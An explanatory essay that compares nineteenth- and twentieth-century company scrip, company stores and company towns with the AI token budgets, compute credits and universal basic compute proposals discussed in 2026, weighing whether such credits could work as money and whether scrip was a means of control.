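# Company scrip and company towns as a precedent for money issued by AI companies

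## How company towns paid, housed and supplied their workers

Company scrip is money that an employer issues and that workers can normally spend only on what the employer sells. From the nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, many mines, lumber camps and plantations paid part of their workers' wages in scrip. Workers spent it at the company store, which the employer owned, and often lived in a company town, where one employer owned most of the housing, shops and services. The British had an older name, the truck system, for paying wages in goods, store credit or tokens instead of coin.

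In a company town, a single firm could be employer, landlord and shopkeeper to the same families. Economists and historians still disagree about how scrip affected the people who used it. Their debate has drawn new interest because of a hypothetical economy in which a few owners of AI systems would supply most goods and also issue the credits used to buy them.

### Why mines built houses and stores

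Coal companies had to dig where the coal was, often far from the nearest town. Richard Timberlake, an economist who favoured privately issued money, describes the usual setting in *Free Market Money in Coal-Mining Communities* (1989), an essay reprinted by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). The country was hilly, with poor farms and few people, and had no streets, schools, houses or banks. He says outside builders and shopkeepers stayed away because a town was expensive to start and the camp might be gone in a few years. The mining company could judge that risk better because it had already surveyed the land. *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns* (Singh, 2023) adds that the company's investments in housing and the mine would succeed or fail together.

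Companies also built housing because few people lived near the new workings, and workers recruited from far off needed somewhere to live. Renting to them let a company recover some of its building costs, as Singh notes of the earlier textile town of Lowell, Massachusetts.

Company towns also needed stores because they were remote. According to *Coal mining scrip a collector shares* (2021), a Daily Advocate newspaper column about Harlan County, Kentucky, the roads there were poor, the railway was the only dependable way out, and the few banks were far away. The company store, often called the commissary, sold everything from food and clothing to the carbide lamps that miners worked by.

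U.S. Steel built Gary, West Virginia, at the start of the twentieth century to supply coal for its furnaces. In Singh's account, the company owned the houses, the schools and the government. The coal company's general superintendent acted as mayor without being elected and could evict residents. Kaymoor, in the same state, ran down the side of a gorge. The National Park Service's *Kaymoor Mine Walking Tour* describes houses and a store at the top, the mine on a ledge partway down, and at the bottom more houses, another store, the schools and churches, and the plant that sorted coal into railway cars.

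The share of miners who lived in company towns depended on how settled the district already was. *The Company Town*, by the economist Lawrence Boyd, gives figures that the United States Coal Commission, a federal inquiry, collected in the early 1920s. The share was 65 to 80 percent in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains, 50 percent in Pennsylvania, 25 percent in Ohio and 10 to 20 percent in most of the Midwest.

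A miner's lease on a company house generally lasted as long as the job, Boyd writes, and the company could end it at short notice, usually five days. Many leases kept out anyone who did not work for the company. Some gave the company the right to enter the house and to make rules for the roads into town, and mine owners sometimes stopped pedlars and deliveries from independent shops. Some employers also required workers to buy at the company store, though Boyd finds that this rule had largely disappeared by the 1920s.

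Some workers built their own housing and paid rent mainly for the land. An account on ExplorePAHistory, a site on Pennsylvania's past, describes six to a dozen immigrant miners sharing a self-built shanty on company land for a rent of fifty cents a month. English-speaking miners in the same account paid four to ten dollars a month for a house.

### From the coal face to payday

A coal loader put a small, numbered brass tag on each car he filled, and a checkweighman at the surface credited him with the coal, according to Coleman (2001) in *Coal Miners and Their Communities in Southern Appalachia, 1925-1941*. Payday came only every two weeks or once a month, so loaders used scrip in the meantime.

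To get scrip, a miner asked the company for an advance on his wages. A clerk checked how much he had earned since the last payday and issued scrip up to that amount, usually ten dollars or less by Timberlake's account, at no interest. The family spent the scrip at the company store, where the payroll window was often located. On payday the company subtracted the scrip, rent and other charges from the miner's earnings and paid him the balance in cash. A former resident quoted in ExplorePAHistory's *Company Store employees, Footedale, 1948*, remembered going as a child with a sister to ask for a dollar in scrip, carrying their mother's shopping list.

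The economic historian Price Fishback (1986) describes the same standard sequence in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, with miners receiving scrip as an advance and cash on payday. There were two important departures from this sequence. In the first, the company lent against wages that the miner had not yet earned. This created a debt, whereas an advance on past work only brings forward money that the company already owes. The Daily Advocate column describes scrip in general as credit against future wages, and Coleman gives examples of such loans, including those to a miner who needed furniture and to one who was hurt and waiting for his compensation cheque.

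In the second departure, scrip was the wage itself. In 1878, Ohio miners complained about "store pay", wages that came only as store credit, and about wages in scrip that only the company would redeem, according to History Matters, a teaching site on American history. Workers paid this way had no cash balance due to them on payday. By the 1920s and 1930s, miners in the Appalachian towns that Coleman studied could choose scrip, cash or some of each on payday.

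At first, companies issued no physical scrip. A storekeeper wrote each purchase in a daybook, copied it into a ledger and sent the total to the payroll office. If the store was a separate business, it needed the worker's permission to collect from his wages. In *Contract Between a Miner and a Store*, a printed form from the Pennsylvania coalfields of the 1880s, the miner agrees that the store may take the price of his family's goods directly from his employer, out of wages due now or later. The form extends to "any other party employing me", so the store could also collect from his next employer.

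Coupon books reduced bookkeeping. The worker signed a form on the first leaf, which the storekeeper tore out and kept for the company's timekeeper, who deducted the book's value from the worker's next pay. The worker then used the coupons like cash. But each coupon could be used only once, and paper wore out and was easy to forge. Metal tokens lasted longer. They came in ordinary denominations, generally with the company's name stamped on them, and Timberlake cites one manufacturer's 1928 sales records, in which the average token was worth about 25 cents.

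Tokens became practical on a large scale once manufacturers adapted the cash register to issue them. A clerk pulled a lever, and the machine paid out the tokens, recorded who had received them and kept a running total. In 1927 the Osborne Register Company of Cincinnati advertised a demonstration in which a ten-year-old issued $600 in scrip to 200 imaginary employees in 55 minutes. The system also reduced the cash employers had to keep on hand.

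Accounts conflict over whether companies redeemed their scrip, that is, exchanged it for ordinary money. Timberlake writes that they redeemed it in standard money on the next payday. The historian Lou Athey, in e-WV, the online West Virginia encyclopedia, writes that companies would not buy it back for cash. The two may partly be describing different things. On payday a miner could receive cash for wages he had not yet drawn, but the company had already charged any tokens he still held against his pay. Companies also had a legal reason to refuse cash on demand. By Timberlake's account, American courts tolerated scrip partly because it could buy only merchandise until payday, and they treated tokens redeemable in lawful money on demand as illegal.

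Miners who needed dollars sooner sold their scrip at a discount, meaning for less than its face value. Buyers in West Virginia in 1908 paid 65 to 85 percent of face value, according to a federal report that Fishback quotes, and most companies forbade the sales. In an interview on FromThePage, a site for transcribed documents, a man who bought copper tokens called "clacker" said miners sold them to him for eighty cents on the dollar to get cash to spend in town. He used the tokens at full value to pay his grocery bills.

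Scrip was widespread. Timberlake counts almost 900 coal companies in West Virginia alone, with about 120,000 miners, that issued some form of it, and he says coal scrip lasted more than 50 years. One collector's catalogue he cites lists 20,000 coal company stores in the United States, Canada and Mexico that used scrip between 1903 and 1958. Another indexes more than 1,100 issuers in 40 states. Fish and fruit canneries, paper companies and farms that hired crop-pickers also issued scrip.

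Most of these figures come from people who collect tokens and should be treated with some care. Paper scrip was more widespread than metal, but little of it has survived. A summary of *I owe my soul to the company store* (2013), a study from Zaragoza University, reports that American coal companies used about 20,000 tokens. That must be the number of different designs, because the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railway Company ordered 547,500 pieces from one manufacturer between 1933 and 1937. Some company towns had company stores but never issued scrip, including Benham and Lynch, two large ones in Harlan County, according to the Daily Advocate column.

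### One month's pay

Surviving pay statements are better evidence for the kinds of deductions than for their amounts. CatalogIt's *Coal Miner's Pay Statement*, a museum record, describes an April 1916 statement from a mine at Kayford, West Virginia, that lists deductions for store debt, doctor and hospital fees and a burial fund. *Miner's Pay Stub, 1945* documents a half-month stub from McIntyre, Pennsylvania, that still has lines for rent, the doctor and the company store, along with newer ones for union dues, taxes and war bonds.

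The most useful source for amounts is a May 1895 column from a Bluefield newspaper that took the miners' side, transcribed in Black Virginia's *Strikers and Their Grievances*. The column describes what an average married miner in West Virginia's Flat Top coalfield earned and owed in a month. It lists the company's charges but has no line for the store or for cash. The table uses the column's figures and adds an invented $9.00 of scrip to complete the statement.

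| Line | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, 38 cars at 75 cents | $28.50 | 1895 column |
| House rent | −$6.00 | 1895 column |
| Blasting powder | −$5.50 | 1895 column |
| Doctor | −$1.00 | 1895 column |
| Coal for the house | −$1.00 | 1895 column |
| Lamp oil | −$0.60 | 1895 column |
| Blacksmith | −$0.50 | 1895 column |
| Squibs (small fuses) and paper | −$0.20 | 1895 column |
| Left for food, clothes and everything else | $13.70 | calculated |
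| Scrip drawn and spent at the store | −$9.00 | invented |
| Cash in the pay envelope | $4.70 | follows from the invented line |

The column prints the charges as $14.30, but the items add up to $14.80, so the table uses that sum. The figures are a campaigner's averages and less reliable than a payroll would be. By these figures, the miner spent $6.80, nearly a quarter of his earnings, on powder, oil, squibs and sharpened tools before he had paid for anything at home.

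If he had drawn the whole $13.70 in scrip, his envelope would have been empty. In that case the clerk drew a wavy line across the statement, and miners called it a "snake" or, Athey adds, a "bobtail check". In a FromThePage oral history from Eckley, Pennsylvania, a snake meant that the store had taken the entire two weeks' pay towards the family's debt, and the family kept getting snakes until it had paid off the debt.

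When work was short, the money a miner had left for food and clothes fell by a larger share than his earnings, because rent and the doctor's fee stayed the same. If the Flat Top miner had filled half as many cars and used half as much powder, oil, smithing and squibs, he would have earned $14.25 and had $2.85 left, about a fifth of the earlier $13.70. Miners' earnings did vary this much. In payroll exhibits from the U.S. Supreme Court's *James Walter Carter vs. Carter Coal Company* (1935), a case over federal regulation of coal, 566 loaders at one mine averaged $98.05 in July 1935. The 47 men who worked all 23 days on offer averaged $131.12, and the five who worked a single day averaged $3.98. Working days also varied from year to year. West Virginia mines ran for an average of 143 days in 1922 and 247 in 1926.

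Boyd reports Fishback's finding that for most miners, no more than 60 percent of a month's pay went on scrip. Some mines' accounts do not mention the store. For example, an undated summary from George's Creek, Maryland, on the local-history site WHILBR, lists $9,000.64 in cash, $199 for the doctor, $91.40 for smithing and $46 for rent.

### How the arrangement varied

Appalachian coal is the best documented case, but other industries combined pay, housing and supplies differently. Wisconsin exempted its lumber companies from a state law that required employers to pay wages in cash. The companies' scrip bought lumber as well as groceries, which may have suited settlers who worked in the camps over the winter, then went back to farms they had or were starting, and needed boards for a house or barn.

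On Louisiana's sugar plantations after the Civil War, owners paid many freed people in tokens or cards that only the plantation store accepted. Thousands of sugar workers struck in 1887 and demanded money instead. The violence that followed at Thibodaux killed dozens of African Americans. Hawaiian sugar planters also ran stores and housed their workers, many of them immigrants on multi-year contracts. Until 1900, courts in Hawaii could jail workers who left before their contracts ended.

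Nitrate works in Chile's Atacama Desert, where nothing grew, paid workers in tokens called *fichas* for use at the works' own store. Strikers at Iquique in 1907 asked for the tokens to be accepted at face value and for the freedom to trade with other merchants. Mexican estates ran a similar shop, the *tienda de raya*, and gave workers advances on their wages. On the henequen (rope fibre) plantations of Yucatán, these debts kept workers from leaving, and the authorities helped return runaways. In other regions, many estate workers owed little and could move. In Britain, payment in goods, known as truck, was common among the miners, ironworkers and nailmakers of the Midlands, where an employer might own none of his workers' houses and operate in a district with many other shops. A copper mine in Devon used tokens called chips as money in the early 1800s, and a nearby hamlet is still called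 Chipshop.

These cases differed most in whether workers could turn scrip into ordinary money, whether other shops were within reach, who owned the houses, and whether debt tied workers to their jobs. These conditions did not always occur together. Coleman writes that mining towns in parts of West Virginia's New River Gorge were as little as a mile apart, so a family in company housing could choose among several stores, order from mail-order catalogues, or take a train to Charleston and back in a day. Nitrate workers in the Atacama had few such choices.

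Economists call a person's best alternative to an arrangement their outside option. For a miner, that might be another mine along the railway line, a family farm or a factory job in a northern city. It could be worth much less to him if quitting also meant losing his house within five days. Where workers have few other employers to turn to, an employer has monopsony power, which lets it hold wages down. The textbook case is a labour market with a single employer. The term applies to the labour market, however many shops a town has, so a town's only employer is not a monopsony if people can easily get to work in the next town.

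Debt peonage means being forced, legally or physically, to keep working for an employer because of a debt to that employer. The Eckley family with a snake on the pay envelope was in debt, but whether it was in peonage would depend on what happened if the father tried to leave. In West Virginia the risk was greatest for new recruits. Companies brought men in on "transportation", paying their fare and supplying them on credit, then required them to work off the debt. Athey writes that the practice led to "vicious incidents of debt peonage" in the state before 1917.

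## What money issued by an AI company could be

An AI token is a small piece of text, often only part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. It is a unit of measurement, unlike the stamped metal tokens that miners carried. A token averages about three-quarters of a word, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*. AI companies meter and bill their services by the token. In *Insert token*, Chang (2026) likens the token to the kilowatt-hour on an electricity bill.

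Prices vary by model. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $5 for a million tokens of input to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic charged $10 for Claude Fable 5, according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026). At the $5 price, having a model read a 3,000-word document would cost about two cents. Bills grow quickly when firms use agents, which are programs that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. A Chinese bank estimated that one agent task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot session, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026).

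A compute credit is a prepaid claim on an AI company's services. ("Compute" is the industry's word for processing capacity.) The issuer can denominate it in ordinary money or in AI tokens, and the choice matters when prices change. At $5 per million tokens, a $100 credit and a credit for 20 million tokens are worth the same. If the price halves, the $100 credit buys 40 million tokens, while the other still buys 20 million, which now cost $50.

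### From a work tool to a means of payment

José Osorio, of Universidad Anáhuac Puebla in Mexico, argues that the legal treatment of a worker's token budget depends mainly on how freely the worker can use it. The abstract of Osorio's paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Osorio on AI Token Budgets for Workers* (2026), sets out a four-level scale. The paper is about Mexican labour and tax law, but the scale also ranks token budgets from least to most like money.

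Credits that a worker can use only for work are at the bottom. Osorio treats them as a tool of the job, not as salary. The closest equivalent in a coal camp was blasting powder. The Flat Top miner of 1895 paid $5.50 a month for his, whereas an engineer with a token budget gets the tokens free.

Osorio counts credits that the worker may also use for personal purposes as a benefit in kind, part of both salary and taxable income. These credits are somewhat like scrip, since the worker can spend them as he likes but only on what one company sells. Unlike scrip, which bought food and clothes at the coal company's store, they buy AI services.

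A balance that the worker can spend at several providers ranks higher still. Osorio compares it to a grocery voucher. The worker can leave a provider that raises its prices, which a miner with scrip could not do unless he found someone to buy the scrip.

Credits that people can transfer to one another and use as payment come closest to money. A landlord who had no use for AI might accept them as rent if he knew somebody else would take them. Scrip sometimes circulated this way. For example, a man who bought copper scrip called "clacker" from miners used it to pay his own grocery bills. Osorio holds that even transferable credits are not money under Mexican law, though they might qualify as a virtual asset.

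Real arrangements do not always fit a single level. The software firm Atlassian gives research and development staff "AI wallets" that they can spend on four AI products. The wallets are as broad as a voucher, but Atlassian describes them as budgets for work tools. China's data agency has begun to treat tokens as tradable without making them a form of pay. Its director, Liu Liehong, called them "settlement units" in March 2026, and in June the agency asked industry to explore token trading. Liu described these units as connecting the supply of technology with commercial demand, so they concern dealings between businesses more than household spending.

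A payment stablecoin would be closer to money than anything on Osorio's scale. It is a digital token that its issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. If an AI company issued one, holders could exchange it for dollars at face value, whereas miners who wanted cash before payday had to accept a discount. The promise depends on the issuer's reserves, and even USDC, a large dollar stablecoin, traded below one dollar for a time in 2023. A company stablecoin would not need any link to AI, since people would value it for the dollars behind it and could spend it wherever shops accepted it.

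### Token budgets in 2026

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, presented the best-known version of the idea of tokens as pay at a company conference in March 2026. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won't be enough* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his prediction that every Nvidia engineer would need an annual token budget. Engineers would earn a few hundred thousand dollars in base pay, and Huang would give them "probably half of that on top of it as tokens". He was describing a future he could imagine, although the article's headline presents this as something Nvidia already paid. Huang also said that job candidates in Silicon Valley were already asking how many tokens came with a position.

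Others made similar calculations that spring. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Buzzing About This New Idea* quotes a Business Insider item that described inference, the running of AI models, as a fourth part of pay after salary, bonus and shares. TechCrunch's *Are AI tokens the new signing bonus* gives the example of an engineer on $375,000 who also receives $100,000 in tokens, so that about a fifth of the total is compute. *Tokens becoming key to woo top AI talent* (Li, 2026) reports that the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna told a candidate who wanted a token allocation written into an offer to think in terms of $100 to several hundred dollars a day. The lower figure comes to $25,000 over a working year of 250 days.

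By the summer many firms were trying to limit the expense. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T had capped their employees' AI use and that Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by it. Atlassian set its wallets at $500 to $2,000 a month. Employees who run out of money have to stop using AI, but they can ask for more. Atlassian told The Guardian that the wallets had increased what staff could spend. These firms were plainly managing a business cost. The executives who had praised heavy token use had presented it as a sign of a productive engineer, and O'Brien found that firms lost enthusiasm once their bills rose faster than their output.

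Chinese technology companies adopted a similar practice. Li reports that several, including Alibaba, Tencent, UCloud and Kunlun Tech, offer free tokens or monthly subsidies. Kunlun gives its technical staff access to AI coding tools and $100 a month for each account. A ByteDance employee told Chang that they used almost a billion tokens a month and were still not near the top of their department's rankings. Chang calls the token a corporate currency that "cannot buy a coffee or pay rent". Some employers push staff to use more tokens. The chairman of 58.com, an information platform, said he tells his teams to use as many as they can, whatever the cost.

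The incentive in a coal camp was different. A mining company sold more goods at its own store when its workers spent more scrip. Atlassian and Kunlun buy AI services from other companies, so each token their staff use costs them money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are closer to the mining company because they sell AI themselves, but their token allowances still mainly give employees something they need for work.

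As of December 2026, no firm is known to have replaced wages with AI credits. Brady (2026), in *CEOs are handing out AI tokens like paychecks*, calls tokens a workplace currency, but employees at Atlassian, Kunlun and elsewhere get them in addition to their salaries. Huang's proposal would also add tokens to salaries. Osorio concludes that in Mexico tokens can be added to a salary but cannot replace it.

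Credits could still replace some cash pay without a firm announcing the change. A commentary carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, points out that a token budget does not vest or appreciate, and that employees cannot bring it to their next salary negotiation. If firms counted tokens as pay, they could hold cash salaries flat and cite growing compute allowances as spending on staff. This is conjecture about future pay, but the accounting problem is real. A mining company that supplied free blasting powder would have reduced its miners' costs, but it could also have used the gift as a reason to refuse them a rise.

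### Universal basic compute and collective ownership

Token budgets go to employees, but universal basic compute, the proposal to give everyone a share of AI computing capacity, would also reach people with no connection to the company that supplies it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had long supported a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and had backed an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. On the All-In podcast in 2024, he wondered whether the future might look more like a world in which "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute", TechSpot reported, GPT-7 being an imagined future model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quotes his reason for preferring this to cash: "You own like part of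 the productivity."

Altman returned to the subject several times. His *Three Observations* (2025) includes a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth among several "strange-sounding ideas" for keeping the balance between capital and labour. That July, he suggested an amount on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as saying "Everybody gets one trillion tokens", which people could trade, pool for joint projects or sell. At $5 per million, a trillion tokens would cost $5 million. Giving that to eight billion people would cost far more than the world economy produces in a year, so the number makes sense only as an illustration or if tokens become vastly cheaper.

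In a 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Altman moved further from cash payments. He said he no longer believed in a universal basic income "as much as I once did", according to JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*. He now wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. This was partly a return to *Moore's Law for Everything*, in which Altman (2021) proposed taxing companies and land to share out the wealth that AI would create.

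Someone who holds compute owns a quantity of a service and must find a buyer if they do not want to use it, whereas someone who holds company shares owns a claim on profits that they can usually sell for dollars. If AI became very cheap, a fixed quantity of compute would lose most of its price, while the shares might rise or fall depending on how much profit the company still made.

Most of the concrete proposals in 2026 concerned shares:

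- In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund for the United States, and in June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026).
- Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership in general but could not accept 50 percent, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, reported.
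- OpenAI later floated a 5 percent stake, which Tom's Hardware valued at about $42.6 billion. Divided among all Americans, it would be worth about $125 each.
- In October Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. Diamandis (2026), in *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*, estimates that this fund and a gift of SpaceX shares to American children together equal roughly two days of the country's pay.

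Weeks objects to leaving such schemes to companies, arguing that private compute credits could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on a corporation. She favours legislation and progressive taxation. TechSpot doubted that many people would welcome compute instead of a monthly cash payment, and expected any scheme OpenAI controlled to face close scrutiny. It pointed to Worldcoin, another Altman project, which was giving about $50 in cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their irises. Several governments had suspended or investigated it. Worldcoin shows that a private issuer can give transferable tokens to large numbers of people it does not employ, although its currency is not a claim on OpenAI's services.

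### Why today's credits are poor money

People can use something as money if others accept it, it holds its value reasonably well, and they can state prices in it. Today's compute credits meet all three conditions poorly.

*ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of acceptance for AI agents that need to pay one another. Prepaid AI tokens belong to one account, so an agent cannot give its unused quota to another agent, and a balance with one vendor is useless at the next. Compute credits are worse money than company scrip in that they are harder to transfer. Miners could sell scrip even where the company forbade it, because whoever held a metal token could spend it. An AI company keeps its credits as entries in its own records and can refuse to transfer them.

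Credits counted in tokens also lose value as AI gets cheaper. In a passage of *Three Observations* quoted by Willison (2025), Altman says that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example is the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Altman also gave the tenfold figure to The Times, according to The AI Corner, a newsletter. At that rate, a credit for a billion tokens that cost $5,000 today would be worth $500 in a year and $50 in two. A person saving in these credits would lose nine-tenths of their value every year, compared with a one-time loss of a fifth for the miner who sold clacker for eighty cents on the dollar.

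The decline is less regular than this arithmetic suggests, because it applies to a fixed level of ability and people often want the newest model. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans asks whether the best models will keep improving, and keep needing more computing power, fast enough to offset the downward pressure on prices from efficiency and new capacity. Prices moved both ways in 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek cut the price of its flagship model by 75 percent in May, while heavy use of agents caused a shortage of computing capacity in China and pushed up the price of cloud services. A claim on a share of capacity, like Altman's "slice", might hold its value better than a fixed number of tokens from an ageing model, but its price would still be hard to predict.

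Tokens are no better for stating prices, because a token from one model is not equivalent to a token from another. Kunlun uses between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens a month and spends about $152,000 on them, an average of 13 to 15 cents per million. OpenAI charged $5 per million for input to GPT-5.6 Sol. An employee offered a billion tokens with a job would not know, from that number alone, whether they were worth $150 or $5,000.

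Li and colleagues propose to solve these problems with ClawCoin, a kind of commodity currency whose value follows the price of compute. The design starts with an index of what several vendors charge for a standard basket of AI work. A computer network publishes the index, and a reserve fund issues and redeems coins at the value the index gives. Agents can then quote prices and pay one another in the coin. Li and colleagues argue that because computing is an agent's main expense, an agent holding $100 cannot know how much work the money will pay for next month, whereas the value of a ClawCoin balance rises and falls with the agent's costs. In a prototype and simulations, agents using the coin could afford a steady amount of work even when prices jumped.

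A currency that followed the price of compute would help an agent but hurt most households in 2026. Households spend most of their money on things like food and housing, and the currency would buy less of both each year as the price of compute fell. The harm is less clear in the hypothetical AI economy. If AI systems produced most goods, the prices of those goods might follow the price of compute more closely, and a compute currency would hold its value better against them. Rent would probably be an exception, because AI cannot make more land in places where people want to live.

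ClawCoin's safeguards would also be weaker in that economy. When compute prices rise, the reserve fund owes every coin holder more, and a rush to redeem could strain it. The security guarantees assume that most vendors report accurate prices. With only three large AI owners, any two acting together would be a majority.

### Scrip and compute credits compared

The table distinguishes company scrip from the compute credits of 2026 and from the credits an AI owner might issue in the hypothetical economy. An AI owner is a firm or person that controls the AI systems that supply goods and services, and the machines those systems run on.

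| | Scrip dollar | Compute credit in 2026 | AI owner's credit (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The employer, which usually ran the store | An AI company, though employers also buy AI services for staff | A company that supplies many of the goods people need |
| Who receives it | The issuer's own workers | Customers who prepay, and employees with work budgets | Possibly people the issuer does not employ |
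| What it buys | Food, clothes and tools at the company store | AI services, usually from one vendor | Whatever the issuer supplies |
| Resale | Common at a discount, though most companies forbade it | Generally impossible, because the balance stays in one account | Allowed in Altman's proposal |
| Redemption | Cash for undrawn wages on payday; accounts conflict on whether companies bought back scrip itself | No cash for an employee's work budget | Depends on the design; a stablecoin would require it |
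| Expiry | Usually no date, but of little use once the store closed | Depends on the issuer's terms; Atlassian sets its budgets by the month | Undecided |

The most important difference is who receives the money. Mining companies issued scrip to people whose work they needed. If enough miners left or went on strike, the company had no coal to sell. Engineers with token budgets are in a similar position, since firms give them tokens to hire them and get more work out of them. Under universal basic compute, people would receive credits whether or not the issuer needed their labour, and an AI owner could cut those credits without losing any production.

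## The view that scrip was a means of control

Many people who used company scrip, and many later historians, saw it as a way to keep workers dependent. On this view, an employer had power over its workers through their pay, their shopping and their housing. Early in the nineteenth century, British reformers argued that an employer who paid in goods could cut wages without announcing it, by charging more for the goods. Benjamin Disraeli dramatised the complaint in his novel *Sybil* (1845), in which miners' wives crowd into a "tommy shop" (slang for an employer's truck shop) and the shopkeeper's son bullies them. In the United States, the miners' union also objected to company housing. By the mid-1930s it had contracts under which miners did not have to live in company houses or shop at company stores.

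### Pay, debt and housing

*Coal token price guide*, a collectors' page, reprints a passage from *Life, Work, and Rebellion* by David Corbin, a historian of the southern West Virginia miners. Corbin writes that only the company that issued the scrip would honour it, so miners had to buy their food, clothing and tools at its store and paid "monopolistic prices". He adds that journalists and Senate committees repeatedly found prices there well above those of local shops, "sometimes three times higher". Investigators tend to go where people are complaining, so the last figure probably describes the worst stores they found and is weak evidence of what most miners paid.

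A family could sell its scrip for cash and shop elsewhere, but only at a discount. *Strategies for Survival* (Greene 1990) draws on interviews with the wives of West Virginia miners who lived in company housing between 1900 and 1950. Small businesses near the camps bought scrip for 60 cents on the dollar, and some banks reportedly paid 90. A family that sold at 60 cents saved money only if the company store's prices were more than two-thirds higher than those in town. At 90 cents, the threshold was about 11 percent. Where the company paid the rest of a miner's wages in cash, a family with savings could avoid this loss by waiting for payday. But Greene writes that many companies paid their employees in scrip, and waiting did not help those families.

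Shopping elsewhere also took time. Fishback argued that many camps were close enough to towns for miners to shop where they liked. Greene replies that a miner's wife had to be home to provide a second lunch if her husband worked overtime, and to have supper and hot bathwater ready when he came out of the mine. In 1923 the one daily train from Beckley to a camp about eight miles away took more than two hours and was often late. Gladys Lowe, a miner's daughter, said her mother made the all-day trip to the nearest town once or twice a year.

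Debt is also part of the argument. Greene writes that many families owed the store a great deal and that it often set no limit on their credit. A family whose pay statement came with a "snake", meaning no cash was left, had to ask for more scrip the same day to eat, so it spent part of the next pay before the miner earned it.

Housing gave the employer more control over miners, because a miner who lost his job also lost his home. Greene reports that in the early part of the century, some companies evicted families for union activity, drunkenness or family quarrels. Companies could also use better houses as a reward. "Aunt Jenny" Wilson, who lived in camps in Logan County, said that a wife could ask for a better house when one became vacant if her husband worked well and the family was not "troublesome". She stayed on good terms with the company until she got the house she wanted. No one had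 threatened her, but while she hoped to move, she had a reason not to complain. This reward was available mainly to white families with skilled jobs. Companies put Black miners' families in separate sections of the camp, often in the older houses.

Corbin and others who take this view think that these holds strengthened one another. A history of company stores on the website of ADP, a payroll company, gives an example. A miner named Fred began looking for another job. When his wife Lillian next went to the store, the bookkeeper had heard about it and refused to give her any more scrip. She said angrily that she hoped the union would come. By the time Fred got home, the company had fired him and given the family three days to leave town. Because one employer controlled the store, the payroll and the houses, a family could lose its groceries, wages and home within days over a rumour about a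 job search.

If this view is right, the store's prices alone don't show how much the company gained. A company could sell flour at a fair price and still use its position to pay lower wages or charge higher rent. It might also accept a smaller profit at the store if the store helped make workers afraid to join a union. But supporters of this view need a way to test it, or they could explain away every fair price by pointing to another part of the arrangement. The evidence would count against the view if miners in company towns did as well overall, in pay, prices, rent and freedom to leave, as similar miners elsewhere.

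Much of the evidence for the control view is testimony. It can show how the system worked from the inside, including threats and favours that no company would record, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they happened. Most of Greene's interviews date from 1989, decades after the women had lived in the camps. She checked what they said against census records, photographs and federal reports, and her sources on the resale of scrip include a former store manager as well as miners' families. The story of Fred and Lillian is weaker evidence because it concerns a single family and ADP retells it second-hand.

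The same testimony suggests that the companies' control was not complete. When a store manager pressed Gladys Lowe's mother to buy from him, she told him she would shop where she pleased. Nannie Jones's husband changed mines whenever he disliked the work, and at one time the family moved every two or three months. But when families moved, they often ended up in another company's house. A federal investigator wrote in 1923 that residents had no remedy for intolerable conditions "except to move to another camp".

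### Debt on Louisiana plantations

The view that scrip was a means of control is strongest where the law also tied workers to their employers, as it did on Louisiana plantations after the Civil War. Cotton planters there relied mainly on sharecroppers, who farmed part of the planter's land and gave up a share of the harvest, typically a third to a half, as rent. Sharecroppers had no income until the harvest and needed food, seed and tools in the meantime. *Strapped for Cash* (Lurvink 2014) describes how a Louisiana law of 1867 gave whoever supplied these goods a claim on the coming crop, called a crop lien. Sharecroppers who had pledged their harvest this way could not deal with other merchants, whereas miners could at least sell scrip that was good at only one store.

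Debt could also make it a crime to leave. In Lurvink's account, the authorities treated a worker who left a plantation without paying what he owed as having broken his labour contract, and Southern states made breaking such a contract a crime. Many freed people could not read the store's accounts, so they could not check what they owed. According to 64 Parishes, a Louisiana history magazine, sharecroppers settling up at the end of the year often cleared only $50 to $150 in a good season and went further into debt in a bad one. Pizzolato (2024) says that sharecropping and tenancy kept African Americans short of cash and "dependent on the whims of landowners".

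Some planters also paid in tokens, which might be marked "not transferable" or be good for only one product, such as bread or meat. The historians Lawrence Powell, Louis Ferleger and Jonathan Wiener concluded that planters paid in tokens to make former slaves buy everything at the plantation store and to keep them from leaving. Workers on the rice fields along South Carolina's Combahee River could wait as long as four years to turn their pay checks into cash. Strikers there in 1876 sang "All we want is the greenback", meaning the paper dollar.

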